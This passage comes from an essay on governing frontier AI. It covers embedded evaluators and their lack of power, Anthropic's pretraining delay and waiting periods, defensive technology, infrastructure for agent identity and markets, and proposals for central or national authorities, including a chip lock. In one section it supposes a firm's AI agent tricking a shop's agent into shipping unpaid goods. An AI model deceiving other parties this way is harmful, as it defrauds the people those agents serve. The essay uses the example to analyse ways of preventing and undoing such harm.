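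*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announces a four-month pilot with OpenAI, staffed by six people. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

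These assessors can publish a warning, say what the company withheld from them, or leave, but they cannot compel a company to do anything. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, but an examiner works for a government that can fine or close the bank, and the bank cannot remove him. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes this lack of power its main complaint, arguing that METR has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. It also argues that the METR staff's social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant. Genoa's podestà also judged the people who had hired him, but he brought soldiers, and whichever clan he sided with would win a fight.

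Assessors could shift the balance of power in a similar way if somebody stronger, such as a government, an insurer or a large customer, acted on their reports. Apollo Research (2026) warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* that the visits "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or their findings carry little weight in decisions. Assessors' main source of influence at present is that a company that expels them after a bad report will look as if it has something to hide, but this works only on a company that has already let them in. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, and the institute could not compel it to.

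Amodei wants a law that requires every leading AI company to admit assessors. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support the assessors' funding, access and independence. Such a law would stop companies from expelling assessors. It would also give established companies a chance to shape the requirements in their own favour, as the network described by Cowen and Sutter did when it shut out Young Guns.

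### Slowing down alone

Anthropic has also tried restraint without any agreement. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and calls it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

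In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay. Amodei's and Lifland's judgments are compatible, since Amodei is describing what a company in a close race loses by delaying and Lifland is describing what everyone else gains. A company with a three-month lead would give up about half of it to postpone the danger by perhaps a twentieth of the time it lost.

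Another of Anthropic's experiments looks more useful. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice throughout the automation of AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei suggests that a law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that wait applied to every model improvement from January 2027, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that all these numbers are very uncertain.

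Amodei's theory of why other companies would follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is a kind of decentralized enforcement. When people take a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Skilled workers thus punish companies by choosing to work elsewhere. This puts real pressure on AI companies because they compete hard for researchers, but he gives only his own experience as evidence.

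This approach probably works better for getting companies to publish risk reports than for getting them to give up a lead. In Caplan and Stringham's terms, a general slowdown resembles an agreement to keep prices high, because each member gains by secretly breaking it while the others comply. Someone would have to monitor the companies and punish any that cheated, and that body could turn them into a cartel. Candidates who turn down jobs also can't stop a Chinese company from taking the lead.

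### Making attacks less useful

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather make strong actors less dangerous than find someone to punish them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) and *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he argues for developing defensive technology faster than offensive technology and spreading it widely, which in Levine and Modica's terms means building walls for everyone. His examples include air filters and vaccines against engineered diseases, software proved secure by computer, and tools that help people check what they read.

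Defensive technology works without anyone having to join a coalition or decide who is guilty. A hospital with secure software is safer whoever attacks it, and a defence that everyone owns is difficult to turn into a cartel. However, the strongest actors can generally install new defences first. Defensive technology makes an advantage less decisive in some kinds of conflict, but it would do little for a country whose suppliers stopped selling it chips, or one that an AI-rich rival was outgrowing peacefully.

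### Identity and markets for agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose handling everyday offences with shared systems comparable to the protocols that secure web pages. These systems would link each agent to a responsible person or company, govern how agents interact, and detect and undo harm. Suppose a firm's agent tricks a shop's agent into shipping goods the firm will never pay for. An identity system would show whose agent it was, an incident report would warn other shops, and a rollback could cancel the order. The shops could then refuse to deal with that firm, even if it used a different agent.

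This resembles what medieval guilds did for merchants and, like the guilds, would help most against an offender that needs many small partners. But a company that runs the identity system could exempt its own agents, as the cheating host did in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulation, or charge competitors for admission. Several interoperable systems would let users switch, provided that a large platform could not make every system recognise its agents on its own terms.

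Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), consider markets in which AI agents trade with each other. They expect these markets to develop by accident, with few barriers between them and the human economy, unless people design them deliberately. They suggest, for example, giving every user's agent the same starting amount of a special currency for bidding on scarce resources.

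If two people each get 100 credits to bid for computing time, they have equal buying power in that market even if one is ten times as rich. If they can buy more credits with money, the richer one can outbid the other again, so fairness depends on keeping credits separate from money. An owner with a better model could still bargain more skilfully with the same 100 credits. The design also restrains only those who take part in the market, and a state with its own data centers doesn't need to.

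### Whether only a central authority would be enough

Each of these proposals is weakest against an actor that nobody else can hurt, and some people conclude that only a central authority could contain one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if technology ever makes mass destruction easy, civilisation will need much stronger policing and effective global governance to survive. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), proposing that only one international body be allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

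Much in the historical record supports the case for a single developer. Coalitions against would-be conquerors usually formed late, and AI may leave much less time to form them. A single developer would have no one to race, so it could be careful. It would also not have to persuade dozens of governments to give up trade whenever someone broke the rules.

But if the consortium broke its own rules, the rest of the world would have given up the only technology that might restrain it. Locke's objection to an absolute monarch applies with more force to a ruler who commands obedient machines instead of people. At the national level, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the Western companies' efforts would concentrate too much power in one project, and might intensify the race with China rather than calm it. Buterin asked his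 followers online whether they would prefer a ten-year delay or a monopoly on advanced AI held by a company, a government or an international body. Most chose the delay in all nine versions of the question, though his followers are not a representative sample of humanity.

The case for a national authority is stronger, because a government that already governs AI companies would not have to conquer anyone to restrain them. Amodei and the AI Futures Project think the government should be able to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring risk is so poor, but still prefers giving the government this power to trusting the companies. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reason for caution, because a government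 that can block a model for being dangerous can also threaten to block one whose maker has refused one of its requests. Courts, elections and other states can still push back against a national government, whereas a world authority would have no rival states to check it.

One way to limit a central power is to let it stop only everyone at once. Buterin suggested in 2025 that large AI chips could contain a lock that needed weekly signatures from three different international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every such chip in the world, so the signers could not switch off one country's data centers and leave another's running. They could not use the power to form a cartel, and any shutdown would affect them along with everyone else. But any one of the three could shut down all the chips by refusing to sign, as one WTO member halted appeals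 by blocking the appointment of judges. The lock would also not restrain a state that made its own chips without it.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems now help decide who gets a loan or what people read. They do not claim that AI is conscious or should count as a person. They trace how each actor gains economic, physical and other kinds of power over the rest, and propose a "federalized, polycentric" system in which the four check one another, modelled on the constitutional principles of separation of powers and federalism.

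Their approach has the advantage of monitoring power before anyone abuses it. They cite evidence that regulators concentrate on AI already in use, after developers have made the choices hardest to undo. It is less clear that AI systems can act as a separate check while companies and governments own and can retrain them, since a company with an obedient model would in effect hold two of the four places.

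The proposal is polycentric only in a loose sense, because it relies on a state whose courts and laws bind the other actors. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors acknowledge that it presupposes a liberal democracy with a market economy, and they leave authoritarian and state-capitalist systems for separate study. The proposal therefore doesn't cover China or relations with China, over which no court has final authority.
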